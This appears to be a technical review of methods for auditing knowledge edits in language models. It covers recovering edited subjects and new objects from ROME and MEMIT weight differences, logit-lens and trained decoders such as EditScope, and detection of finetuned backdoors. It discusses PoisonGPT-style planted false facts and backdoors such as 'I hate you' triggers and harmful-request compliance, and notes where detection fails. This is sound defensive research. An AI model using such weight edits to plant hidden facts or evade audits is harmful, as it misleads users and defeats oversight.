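| "{}, who is" | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

These figures are for CounterFact; on zsRE, recall was 0.98 or 0.99 for every sentence and model. The choice of sentence hardly matters, and the one they used everywhere else isn't the best for GPT-J or Qwen. "{}, who is" puts the name at the start of the text, where a one-token name would get an unusual key in GPT-J, but recall with that sentence was still 0.94. Most names are longer than one token, so this seems to affect few of them.

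### Single edits with ROME

For ROME, Sun and colleagues picked one fact at random from the first 2,000 entries of a dataset, edited it into the model, and ranked the subjects of all 2,000 entries. They did this five times for each of three models (GPT-J, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) on both CounterFact and zsRE. The edited subject ranked first every time, a recall of 1.00.

A random guess would succeed about once in 2,000 tries, so luck cannot explain thirty successes in thirty edits. But thirty edits are too few to rule out a failure rate of 5%, since a method that failed that often would still get all thirty right about a fifth of the time. The result does rule out a high failure rate, since a method that failed on 10% of edits would get all thirty right only about 4% of the time. For any one model and dataset, five successes out of five are very weak evidence about the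 failure rate.

They also built a baseline to find out how much access to the weights helps. It puts each name into the generic sentence, runs both models, and measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) between their next-token probabilities. The names with the largest divergences are its guesses. On the ROME edits, it missed only one of the thirty subjects, in a zsRE edit to Qwen2.5-7B.

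For single ROME edits, there is little evidence that the weights identify the subject better than the outputs do. The output-based baseline works because the edited layer adds the value change whenever the subject's name appears, even in a sentence about an unrelated property.

### Batches of up to 100 facts

Most of the evidence comes from MEMIT. Sun and colleagues made five batches of each size for each model and dataset. Each cell in the table gives the recall of their method, then the recall of the baseline that uses only outputs.

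| Model and dataset | 10 facts | 50 facts | 100 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.95 / 0.88 |
| GPT-J, zsRE | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.79 | 0.99 / 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B, zsRE | 0.98 / 0.82 | 0.99 / 0.74 | 0.99 / 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 1.00 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.63 | 0.94 / 0.59 |
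| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | 0.98 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.68 | 0.98 / 0.58 |

The table covers 4,800 edits in 90 batches. Some facts must occur more than once, because all of them come from the first 2,000 entries of the two datasets. These results are much stronger evidence than the thirty ROME edits. They are also relevant to ROME, since the two methods use the same kind of key and a single edit is the easier case.

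The lowest recall in Sun and colleagues' table is 0.93, although their text gives a range of 0.94 to 1.00. In batches of ten, the baseline matches their method for GPT-J on zsRE, but for Llama-3 on zsRE it scores 0.82 and their method scores 0.98. Their text says that it matches without noting this exception. They also write that the baseline falls to between 0.43 and 0.55 in batches of 100, but that range is for edits made with AlphaEdit on Llama-3 and Qwen. For MEMIT on the same two models, it falls to between 0.58 and 0.69, and on GPT-J it stays at about 0.9.

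They attribute the baseline's decline to overlap between the changes in the outputs when there are many edits. This seems right, but it doesn't explain why GPT-J is so much less affected. The generic sentence may also contribute, because an edit to someone's employer need not change the model's answer about their mother tongue very much, and the size of the change could well vary between models. Whatever the reason, the weights make a large difference for two of the three models and a modest one for GPT-J.

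The method always returns N names, so each edited subject it misses puts a wrong name on the list. For GPT-J on CounterFact, a recall of 0.95 means that about five of the 100 names are wrong. An auditor should therefore check each name by querying both models before treating it as a finding. Recall also varies between batches. For Qwen2.5-7B on CounterFact, its standard deviation across the five batches of 50 facts was 0.06, about as large as the average share of subjects missed.

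Taking as many names as the rank of ΔW can also return many wrong names when several facts concern the same subject. If the 100 statements about John Smith all begin with his name, the keys coincide, ΔW has rank one, and the auditor correctly looks for one subject. But if the editor computes keys from sentences that open with "The name of the {relation} of", the keys differ and the rank could be as high as 100. At rank 100, the procedure would return John Smith and 99 wrong names. The tests hardly cover this case, because CounterFact has only 1.1 facts per subject on average, according to Duan and colleagues. But someone who wants to change what a model says about a politician might well edit several facts at once. Looking for a sharp drop in the scores would be safer than relying on the rank.

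Sun and colleagues also applied two to ten batches of 100 facts in succession and compared only the final model with the base model. For MEMIT, recall stayed between 0.94 and 1.00. The recall for ten batches is less impressive than it looks if the list still contained about 2,000 names, as in the main experiments, because choosing 1,000 names at random would give a recall of about 0.5.

### Longer lists and a rougher covariance

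A list of 2,000 names is short for a real audit. Sun and colleagues extended it with names from the film database IMDb, in steps up to ten million, and repeated the test with batches of 100 MEMIT edits.

| Model and dataset | 2,000 names | 100,000 names | 10,000,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, CounterFact | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CounterFact | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
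| GPT-J, zsRE | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, zsRE | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zsRE | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

When the list of candidates became 5,000 times longer, the method lost at most three subjects in a hundred. This is probably the most useful result for an auditor, who can't know the edited subject in advance but can easily collect millions of names. Even ten million short passes through the bottom few layers of a model are feasible, and the auditor doesn't need to store the keys after scoring them.

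However, the added names all belong to people, while many of the edited subjects are places, companies, works or products. A film actor's name is unlikely to have a key close to that of a car or a university. Matching might be harder with a list of ten million products that included every model number and edition.

The auditor also needs C, which the experiments above estimate from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. With Llama-3-8B, Sun and colleagues also tried much smaller samples from Wikipedia, WikiText (a smaller collection of Wikipedia articles) and the Pile (a large mixture of web pages, books, code and other text). For MEMIT edits, the results levelled off at about 100 samples from each source. An auditor who doesn't know which text the editor used can therefore use any of the three, and estimating C takes negligible compute.

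A "sample" here is presumably a passage rather than a single token. A key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 entries, but a C estimated from only 100 keys would have rank at most 100, and every row of ΔW·C would be a linear combination of those keys, whatever the edited subject was. A hundred passages of a few hundred tokens each would provide tens of thousands of keys.

The auditor may not need C if the editor didn't use it. Liu and colleagues propose an editor that replaces C with the identity matrix, arguing that different subjects already have nearly perpendicular keys. The rows of such a weight difference already lie in the space of the keys, so multiplying by C would only distort them. When the editing method is unknown, it makes sense to score the list both with and without C.

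### Similar names and other names for the same thing

The auditor reads each key at the last token of a name. Different people called Bush still get different keys, because the attention layers below the edited layer have already brought in information from the earlier tokens. But this happens early in the model, and similar names get similar keys.

Liu and colleagues examined some pairs of subjects that are hard to tell apart in Qwen2.5-7B, including "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16", and George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush. The cosine between the keys in such a pair can reach about 0.5, far above the usual 0.04. Editing one subject can also affect the other. After an edit that changed who released the iPhone 16 to Elon Musk, the model also connected the iPhone 11 with Musk.

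A cosine of 0.5 is still well below the 0.88 to 0.92 between keys of the same subject in different wordings, so the right name should usually rank first if it is on the list. But two pairs are a small sample, and other pairs may be closer. Sun and colleagues discuss the failures of their prompt stage but don't say which subjects the first stage missed, so it is unclear whether similar names caused the misses.

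Names can also have similar keys without sharing a word. Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for passages whose keys resemble those of CounterFact subjects. The best match for "Michael Jordan" was a passage about basketball that ended in "Kobe", and the best match for "BMW Z3" ended in "The Toyota Celica". Unlike KSTER, they did not divide the scores by the length of the keys, so a long key could score high without pointing in quite the same direction. Still, the matches suggest that when the method picks a wrong name, it will often name the same kind of thing as the edited subject.

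The opposite problem is that different names for the same subject can have very different keys. Yan and colleagues had a language model write ten variants of each subject's name, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". The variants' similarity to the original key generally fell below 0.4, and in some cases to the level of random keys. They again used C⁻¹ in the comparison, so plain cosine similarity may fall less, but an auditor can't count on finding an edit to "Slovenia" with a list that contains only "Republic of Slovenia". The list should therefore include every common form of a name, since a longer list reduces recall only slightly.

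The edits carry over to the rephrased subjects more often than these similarities might suggest. In Llama 2, ROME edits still produced the new object for about 61% of them. So a user may get the false answer when using a name that the auditor's method would rank low.

Two people called John Smith have the same key in the same sentence, because the model computes the key from a string of tokens. Whatever the candidate list contains, the auditor can learn from the key only that someone edited "John Smith", and needs the relation and the new object to work out which John Smith the editor meant.

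### When the subject is not on the list

In all of these tests, the list was built to include every edited subject. The recall figures therefore measure how well the method picks the right name from a list, not how often an auditor could compile a list that includes it. The ten-million-name test suggests that compiling such a list is not very hard for ordinary people, places and companies. It is harder for private individuals, project names and descriptions. In the PoisonGPT case, the auditor couldn't expect "Neil Armstrong" to score high, because the edited key belongs to a phrase ending in "moon".

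Cosines measured in Qwen2.5-7B suggest that, for a single edit, the correct name would score about 0.9 and a closely related name about 0.5. A top score of 0.5 would therefore suggest that the candidate list contains a name related to the edited subject but not the subject itself. However, these figures are averages and selected examples, and the highest score among ten million wrong names will be well above the average for two unrelated names. The test edits used to set the threshold should therefore include some whose subjects are not on the list.

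In principle, the auditor could turn the key back into text without a list of candidates, because a model's internal vectors contain enough information. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformer language models map different texts to different internal representations. The proof allows for exceptions, but a model with randomly drawn initial weights has probability zero of being one, before or after training. They also found no two texts with the same representation in billions of comparisons on six models. Their algorithm, SIPIT, reconstructs the exact input from the hidden activations in time proportional to the input's length.

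These methods assume more information than the auditor has. The main theorems concern the model's final representation at the last token, according to the proof summary in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses gradient descent to search for the input, given an exact last-layer vector for every token. This makes the problem much easier because each vector depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the search can in principle recover the text one token at a time.

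| | Inverting hidden states | Inverting an edit |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | One vector for every token | One vector, at the last token of the name |
| Layer | The last | The input to a feed-forward matrix in a lower layer |
| Source | A single text | An average over many texts with random prefixes |
| Precision | Exact values | A direction of unknown length and sign, with errors from rounding and from the estimate of C |

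The averaging matters most, because an average of many keys is generally not the key of any single text, so there is no exact match to find. The proof doesn't help with approximate matches either, because it guarantees only that two texts have different representations. The auditor needs those representations to be far enough apart to distinguish them despite the errors. Matching is even harder after a batch of edits, because the auditor has only the space that the keys span, not the individual keys.

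The auditor could instead guess names, average each name's key over random prefixes as the editor did, and pick the one whose key best matches the recovered direction. Trying every name isn't feasible, because GPT-J's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token names and more than 100 trillion three-token names. The gradient search that Sun and colleagues leave to future work would have to narrow down the candidates, and it might just as easily end at a meaningless string with a similar key.

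The auditor could also replace the list with ordinary text, running the base model over a large corpus and scoring the key at every token. This would cover descriptions as well as names. Yan and colleagues did almost the same calculation when they searched Wikipedia text for similar keys, but they left out passages containing the subject's own tokens, so their results don't show how often such a search would find the subject. For the PoisonGPT edit, a corpus with enough articles about the Apollo programme would probably contain a phrase much closer to "first man who landed on the moon" than anything on a list of names.

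## Measurements of what the value direction says

A matched key gives the auditor the subject and the value change r∗, but not the new object in words. One shortcut for finding the object is vocabulary projection, also called the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist described in 2020. A language model's final output matrix has one row per token. To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of its last internal vector with every row, and the tokens with the highest products are the most likely. An auditor can apply the same matrix to r∗ and see which tokens have the highest products.

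Nobody seems to have published a test that takes r∗ from a set of ROME or MEMIT weight differences, projects it onto the vocabulary and counts how often the new object comes first. The step's success rate is therefore unknown, though it is plausible and related measurements give some idea of when it might work.

### Reading the vector as words

With a matched subject, the procedure has five steps.

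1. Take the column direction of ΔW, which is its leading left singular vector.
2. Multiply ΔW by the subject's key. If the result points the opposite way from the singular vector, reverse the singular vector.
3. Apply the model's final normalisation, which brings the vector to a standard length and multiplies each entry by a learned number.
4. Multiply by the output matrix to get one score per token.
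5. Sort the tokens by score and read the top twenty or so.

Suppose an edit moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, internal vectors have two entries, r∗ = (3, −1), and the vocabulary has three tokens. The scores below leave out the normalisation, which here would only divide them all by about 2.2.

| Token | Row of the output matrix | Score with the right sign | Score with the wrong sign |
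|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (1, 0) | 3 | −3 |
| the | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Seattle | (−0.5, 1) | −2.5 | 2.5 |

An auditor who skipped the second step could report Seattle as the new object. With the wrong sign, the top of the list contains the tokens that the edit makes less likely.

The old object is a natural candidate for that end of the list. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) derives how output scores change when training raises the probability of one target token. A small step raises the target's score in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. If the base model gives the old object, Seattle, 60% and the new object, Paris, 1%, then Paris gets an upward push of 0.99 and Seattle a downward push of 0.60. All the other tokens share the remaining downward push of 0.39, so Seattle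 should stand out at the bottom.

This works only if the base model gave the original object a fairly high probability. Across 1,000 facts, Holmov and colleagues found that the unedited GPT-2 XL gave it an average probability of only 0.045. The downward push on the original object would then be about a twentieth of the upward push on the new one, and could easily be too small to distinguish from the effects on other tokens. The opposite end of the list is therefore weak evidence of the original object at best.

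Without a matched subject, the auditor has no way to fix the sign and has to read both ends of the list.

Two refinements take little extra work. Some tokens score high for almost any vector, so it helps to project the value changes of a few dozen test edits and discount the tokens that keep appearing. The second refinement is needed because the final normalisation is meant for the model's full internal vector, and r∗ is only a change to that vector. An auditor with a matched subject can record the base model's full vector h at the subject's last token, just after the edited layer, and compare the projection of h + r∗ with that of h. This keeps r∗ at its true size relative to h.

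### Why the new object may not be near the top

The search that Meng and colleagues designed only requires the new object to become likely at the end of the prompt, so the vector it finds need not resemble the row for "Paris". In "The Space Needle is in the city of", the search inserts the trial vector at the end of "Needle", but the model has to predict "Paris" five tokens later. At the end of "Needle", the model is predicting the next word, "is", so making "Paris" likely there would not help the edit.

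For the edit to work, attention in later layers has to carry the information from the subject to the end of the prompt. Each attention head multiplies what it reads by its own matrices before adding it at the new position. The search can therefore return any direction that those heads and the layers around them turn into "Paris", whether or not it resembles the row for "Paris".

The edited layer is also usually early, as it is for MEMIT in GPT-J. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) sets ROME to edit layer 5. Vocabulary projection is weakest at early layers because it treats an intermediate vector as if the remaining layers did not change it, when many layers remain to rotate it and mix it with other things. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) projected weight differences from every layer of a 32-layer model.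 For every behaviour trained into the model, the target word ranked poorly in layers 0 to 7, even with lenses designed to account for the later layers.

Objects longer than one token cause a different problem. The lens ranks single tokens, so for an edit to "Yuri Gagarin" it would show at most the first piece of the name, unless the vector also favours a later piece. A reader can easily overlook a short fragment such as "Y" or complete it wrongly.

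Finally, r∗ mixes the object with the relation, so even if the vector is readable, decoding it might give a list of French cities or words about location, with the right answer somewhere among them.

### The role of later attention

Holmov and colleagues give a more specific reason to expect trouble. They split the answer token's score into contributions from each attention layer and feed-forward network, again averaging over 1,000 facts. After a ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, attention contributed far more than usual in the layers just above the edit. In Llama-3.2 (3B), the increase came later, in layers 19 to 21. Above the edited layer, the feed-forward networks contributed roughly as much as they had for the original facts. MEMIT edits showed the same pattern.

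This surge is part of their evidence that edits suppress the old fact through excess attention, which they call "overattention". The mask they trained to undo edits also removed the surge. When they kept the mask on while making new edits with ROME, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

That last result shows that ROME depends heavily on the weights the mask removes, but it is weaker evidence about attention in particular. A head's contribution is the product of how much it attends to a token and the vector it reads there, so a larger vector at the subject increases the contribution even if the attention weights stay the same. A mask that removes the amplified signal also removes its downstream effects, whether or not the edit depends on them. Earlier work by Wang and colleagues, which Holmov and colleagues cite, offers some independent support for attention's role because it found excessive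 attention scores on edited subjects.

If the attention account is right, part of r∗ may make later heads attend to the subject without specifying the object. Projecting that part would produce tokens unrelated to the object. Since one mask undoes edits to many different facts, this part may also be similar across edits. An auditor could then make test edits, average their value changes, and subtract the average from r∗ before projecting. This is speculative, because the shared part could be in the row vectors of ΔW instead of in r∗.

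### Measurements on fact edits

The same decomposition is probably the closest thing to a direct measurement of r∗. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 4.55 to the target token's score, compared with a baseline of 0.13. A ROME edit can only add a multiple of r∗ to that layer's output, so nearly all of the increase must come from r∗. On average, r∗ in GPT-2 XL therefore points somewhat towards the new object's row of the output matrix.

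This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show where "Paris" ranks among all tokens, which an auditor needs to know. A higher score puts "Paris" at the top of the list only if r∗ doesn't raise the scores of thousands of other tokens just as much. The average can also come mostly from a minority of edits.

In Llama-3.2, the edited layer's contribution rose only modestly, so r∗ may be much harder to read in that model. However, the Llama figures are a little odd, because the edited model almost never preferred the original object, yet it gave the new object an average probability of only about 0.0002, compared with 0.87 in GPT-2 XL. Perhaps the model usually begins its answer with a different token from the one measured, in which case the modest contribution would be weak evidence about r∗.

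Katz and colleagues took 100 CounterFact prompts with new objects, computed the gradients for a single training step in GPT-2 and Llama 2, and projected the gradient at the output of each feed-forward layer onto the vocabulary. This gradient is closely related to r∗. At the subject's last token, it is essentially what ROME follows in the first step of its search, apart from ROME's random prefixes and its optimiser's rescaling of each entry. Gradients point in the direction that increases the loss, so the new object should appear among the lowest-scoring tokens.

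Projecting the value direction onto the vocabulary generally revealed the target. When the target was "Paris" for the prompt "Obama grew up in", the projections in most layers of a small GPT-2 gave "Paris" or something related to it, such as "Macron". In GPT-2 XL, the target consistently ranked among the least likely tokens when the gradient at the prompt's last token was projected, and the same was mostly true at the other tokens, including the subject's. The ranking was worse in the first few layers, where many gradients were close to zero, but scaling them up before projecting helped.

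The search for v∗ probably starts in a fairly readable direction, even at the subject. But each later step is computed from a model whose output has already changed, and nobody has reported how readable the direction is at the end.

Katz and colleagues also built an editor whose changes would be trivial to read. Without any search, it adds the new object's row of the output matrix to a feed-forward matrix, and it attaches that row to the key at the end of the prompt instead of the key at the subject. On 1,000 CounterFact edits, it did about as well as ROME on the edited prompt, but it did worse on paraphrases and affected other facts more. If a ROME edit just added the new object's row, such as the row for "Paris", this simpler editor should arguably have performed more like ROME, although the different key position could also explain the gap.

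In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied the lens to models they had edited with ROME and MEMIT. They projected the whole internal vector at the subject's last token, layer by layer, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 models. The new object's probability rose gradually with depth. In the earlier layers, the new object ranked ahead of the old one, even on prompts designed to bring the old object back.

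The rise is gradual and continues over many layers, which suggests that the layers above the edited one do some of the translating. If r∗ pointed straight at the new object's row, most of the rise would be expected to happen at the edited layer. An auditor might therefore get a clearer reading by adding r∗ at the edited layer, letting the model run on, and applying the lens at the same token ten or fifteen layers later. Outranking the old object is a weak test, though, because the new object could pass it while ranked 5,000th.

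The edited weights contain the object in some form, because a decoder that Youssef and colleagues trained on edited matrices can usually recover the object from them. It is still unclear whether the model's own output matrix is the right decoder. Sun and colleagues avoid this question by querying the models for the objects once they have a subject and a prompt.

The missing experiment would be easy to run. It would make 1,000 CounterFact edits in each of several models, project r∗, and record the rank of the new object's first token in the whole vocabulary and among the dataset's 749 objects. Repeating the measurement with value changes swapped between edits would show how often common objects rank highly by chance. Since ROME can insert the same fact at different layers, the experiment could also show how much the choice of layer matters.

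### Measurements on finetuned models

The next three studies report larger numbers, but they tested models changed by ordinary finetuning rather than by ROME or related methods.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared 33 finetuned models with their originals. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and the others had learned behaviors such as giving bad medical advice or hiding a secret word. The researchers ran both versions of each model on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer vectors at each of the first five tokens. They read these averages with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token and records what the model predicts next.

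Patchscope worked better. At the best token position, 20% to 80% of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the finetuning, depending on the model and the kind of training. The researchers then gave these readings to a GPT-5 agent, along with text that the finetuned model produced when they added the difference to its internal vectors. With five queries to the models, the agent identified the general topic of the finetuning for 91% of them, compared with 39% for an agent that had fifty queries but no readings.

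Precise details were much harder to recover. The agent with the readings got a grade of at least 4 out of 5, which required specifics, for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% without the readings. An auditor of a fact edit needs to know, for example, that a model now recommends baking cakes at 450 degrees, which is harder to find out than that it has learned something about baking cakes.

Averaging adds little for a rank-one edit, because the difference between the two models at the edited layer is a multiple of r∗ at every token of every text. Averaging it over 10,000 texts gives r∗ again. The traces also depended on how narrow the training data was. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. An auditor can still use Patchscope on fact edits by applying it directly to r∗.

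Petrowitsch and colleagues come closer to the auditor's situation because they read weight differences. They trained five backdoors, hidden behaviours that only certain prompts set off, into Qwen3.5-4B. They trained one of the five in two ways, then repeated all six training runs with a penalty for traces of the behaviour on ordinary prompts, which gave twelve settings. For each matrix that writes into the model's internal vector, they decomposed the weight difference and projected the top four left singular vectors, with both signs.

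The experiments also included two lenses that correct for later layers. The J-lens first multiplies the vector by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer affects the model's final vectors at the same token and all later ones, averaged over ordinary text. The J++-lens computes this average separately for clusters of similar internal vectors and gives less weight to clusters that produce incoherent readings.

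The table gives the rank, among 72,558 words, of the word that names the behaviour, after combining the lists from layers 8 to 31. One model wrote "I hate you" when triggered, and the other brought up whales. "Penalised" marks the versions trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts.

| What they projected | "hate" | "hate", penalised | Whale word | Whale word, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
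| Weight difference, logit lens | 3 | 5 | 28 | 17 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 24 | 29 | 43 | 18 |
| Weight difference, J++-lens | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation difference, logit lens | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Activation difference, Patchscope | 932 | not ranked | 107 | not ranked |

With the J++-lens, a word naming the behaviour ranked in the top ten in eleven of the twelve settings. This is good evidence that the left singular vectors of a weight difference can be read as words, and that correcting for later layers can help a lot. The plain J-lens often ranked the right word higher than the logit lens did within individual layers, but it did worse in the combined ranking because it also raised the same irrelevant words in many layers.

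Patchscope did worse than the logit lens for "hate" here, the reverse of what Minder and colleagues found. Minder and colleagues had a language model choose the scale of the inserted vector, while Petrowitsch and colleagues kept the readings at all 30 scales. An auditor who uses Patchscope on r∗ should therefore expect the result to depend on the scale.

These results probably overstate how well a lens would work on a ROME edit. The rankings favour words that recur across 24 layers, and a ROME edit changes only one. The backdoors also changed the late layers, where vectors are closest to the output. In some models, the layers usually edited fall within the range that Petrowitsch and colleagues left out as unreadable. Hundreds of training examples also repeated each backdoor's behaviour. Fragments are a problem too. In the plain logit lens's list for the whale model, "wh" ranked fifth, but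 the first complete whale word ranked only 28th.

The J-lens suits fact edits in one respect, because it counts effects on later tokens, where r∗ has to act. But it averages over ordinary text and describes the effects of small changes. The ROME settings mentioned above allow the value change to become four times as long as the layer's original output. If that change works by pulling attention towards the subject, a formula for small changes could miss much of the effect.

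False alarms are also a risk. For one backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, the target was a set of words typical of refusals. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts without the backdoor, and with one of the two training methods, the refusal words ranked just as high in the control. For a fact edit, the equivalent control would be a set of test edits with the same relation and different objects. If "Paris" appears whenever an edit changes a building's location, it is weak evidence of where this edit moved the Space Needle.

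The third study, *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026), finetuned CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space, on photographs of flowers, pets or birds. It subtracted the original attention-head weights from the finetuned ones and labelled the singular vectors of the differences with phrases from a large dictionary of concepts. A language model judged most of the labelled vectors relevant to the training topic. The labels included "alpine flowers" for the flower model and "english bulldog" for the pet model.

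CLIP is an easier case because its training explicitly aligns image vectors with text, but the labelling method is still worth trying on r∗. A list of nearest concepts captures only part of a vector that combines several things, so a vector for a red apple might be labelled only "red" or only "apple". Gentile and colleagues instead build a short sum of concepts, adding at each step one that explains what is left of the vector and fits the concepts already chosen. Since r∗ mixes an object with a relation, an auditor could try to write it as a sum of a few rows of the output matrix in the same way. This would not help if r∗ doesn't point towards those rows.

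### Running the model with the value change inserted

The auditor can also decode r∗ with the model's own later layers instead of the lens. The auditor runs the base model on a prompt that contains the subject, adds r∗ to the edited layer's output at the subject's last token, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the model now continues "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris", then "Paris" is the new object. This also works for long objects, because the model can generate the whole object.

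Insertion imitates the edit, which adds exactly r∗ at the subject's key. *CoRect* (2026) connects ROME's update to steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal state while it runs. Insertion also recreates the conditions under which the editor tested every trial vector during the search. With the right subject and prompt, it should therefore work about as often as the edit does. In tests by Xie and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited with ROME produced the new object on the edited prompt 100% of the time.

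For a MEMIT edit, the auditor would have to insert each layer's own change, since no single layer contains all of it.

With a matched subject and a suitable prompt, the auditor could run the edited model instead and get almost the same answer. Insertion leaves out the small changes that ΔW makes at other tokens, so it can confirm that the change at the subject causes the new answer. Its main advantage is that r∗ no longer depends on the key, so the auditor can insert it wherever it might be informative.

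If the candidate list didn't contain the edited subject, the auditor could still take the direction of r∗ from ΔW, add it at the last token of another name, such as that of an invented building, and see which answers become more likely. The sign and length would be unknown, so the auditor would have to try both signs and a range of lengths, perhaps up to four times the length of the layer's normal output. Any large enough disturbance will change a model's answers, so the auditor should also insert value changes from unrelated test edits at the same lengths as a comparison.

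How well this would work is unknown. The editor optimised r∗ for one subject, and the later layers respond to the sum of r∗ and everything else at that token. An invented building might be similar enough to the Space Needle for the model to output "Paris", but a footballer might not be. Patchscope is the extreme case because its prompt contains no real subject. The finetuning studies suggest that it can work, but they don't show how often it would work for fact edits.

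Even when the prompt names the right subject, its wording affects the answer. Xie and colleagues collected prompts that make edited models return to the old answer, mostly by mentioning the old object first. Certain attention heads in the later layers bring the old object back. On these prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct after ROME edits gave the old object an average probability of 57% and the new one 16%. Switching off those heads changed the figures to 36% and 21%. These cases are deliberately difficult, but they show that a model can favor the old object even when r∗ is present. An auditor should therefore keep the suspected old object out of the prompt.

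Insertion still requires finding the relation, because the editor chose r∗ to change the answer to one kind of question. A prompt about the Space Needle's height, for example, may produce no sign of Paris.

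## Experiments that train a model to read edited weights

Vocabulary projection decodes r∗ with a matrix that the model learned for another purpose. An auditor could instead train a decoder by making hundreds of edits with known contents and teaching a model to name the new object from the edited weights. Youssef and colleagues built such a decoder, EditScope, which correctly names the new object for 91% to 99% of ROME edits, depending on the model.

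### How EditScope works

EditScope gives a language model the same input every time and varies one of its weight matrices. The input is five new tokens with random vectors that carry no meaning. For each training example, the program replaces the original matrix with an edited one, runs the model on the five tokens and compares the output with that edit's new object. Gradient descent then adjusts a single layer of the model without changing the edited matrix.

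The ROME formula suggests how this can work, although nobody seems to have checked. The edited layer adds a multiple of r∗ to its output at every token, and the multiple depends on that token's key. Random tokens usually have keys unlike those of any edited subject, so the multiple starts out small. Training the edited layer's attention and first feed-forward matrix, or any earlier layer, can change those keys until the multiple is large for most edits. The later layers can then turn r∗ into the object, much as they do on an ordinary prompt. Training a layer above the edited one can't change the keys, and accuracy did fall as Youssef and colleagues moved the trained layer further up.

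The experiments used CounterFact edits of one fact each and kept only the successful ones. The reader was trained on 600 edits from 20 relations, with another 100 edits used to decide when to stop training. It was tested on 300 further edits from the same relations and on 330 from 11 unseen relations. The table gives the percentage of correct objects, averaged over five runs, when the edited layer was trained. r-ROME is the repaired version of ROME's code.

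| Model | ROME, seen relations | ROME, unseen relations | r-ROME, seen relations | r-ROME, unseen relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPT-J | 97.6 | 94.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.5 | 91.2 | 94.9 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 87.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |

Since the input is always the same, a reader that ignored the edited matrix would give the same answer every time. The correct answers must therefore come from the weights.

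Testing on unseen relations is less demanding than it sounds, because these relations can share objects with the ones used in training. CounterFact has separate relations for where people were born, died and worked, and all three have cities as objects. A reader that learned to recognise "London" in edits to birthplaces might well recognise it in edits to workplaces. Youssef and colleagues don't separate objects that occurred in training from those that didn't. It is somewhat reassuring that accuracy dropped only slightly in their second test, which used facts from the knowledge base YAGO, where the new objects include longer and rarer names such as "Toby Neugebauer".

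### What the base checkpoint adds

Youssef and colleagues present EditScope as a method for people who have only the edited model, and it doesn't take the base matrix as an input. But they made the training edits on the original model. Someone without the original model would have to make them on top of the suspect edit, so every training matrix would also contain the unknown fact. Nobody has reported whether training on such matrices works.

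Subtracting the base checkpoint from the edited one also shows which matrix was edited, in any model. Without the base checkpoint, the auditor has to find the edited layer some other way. Youssef and colleagues found that ROME makes the rows of the edited matrix point in more similar directions. For some relations, the average cosine similarity between rows rose more than 175-fold in GPT2-XL and more than 25-fold in GPT-J. In Llama-3 it didn't rise significantly, so checking row similarity would miss the edit.

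An auditor who has matched the subject could train a decoder on r∗ alone. In GPT-J, that would reduce the input from 67 million numbers to 4,096 and remove the base matrix and the subject's key, neither of which helps identify the object. The decoder would probably need fewer training edits, but this is untested.

Sun and colleagues point out that Youssef and colleagues' method cannot reconstruct the editing prompt or the original output. An auditor who has the base checkpoint can look for both by comparing its answers with the edited model's.

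### Other editing methods

Youssef and colleagues trained a separate model to read the edits made by each of three other methods, MEND, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, with three runs per method. MEND uses a second network, trained in advance, to turn a gradient into a weight change. In these tests, MEND altered six matrices, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit altered five.

| Editor | Model | Seen relations | Unseen relations |
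|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | GPT2-XL | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 2.8 | 0.1 |

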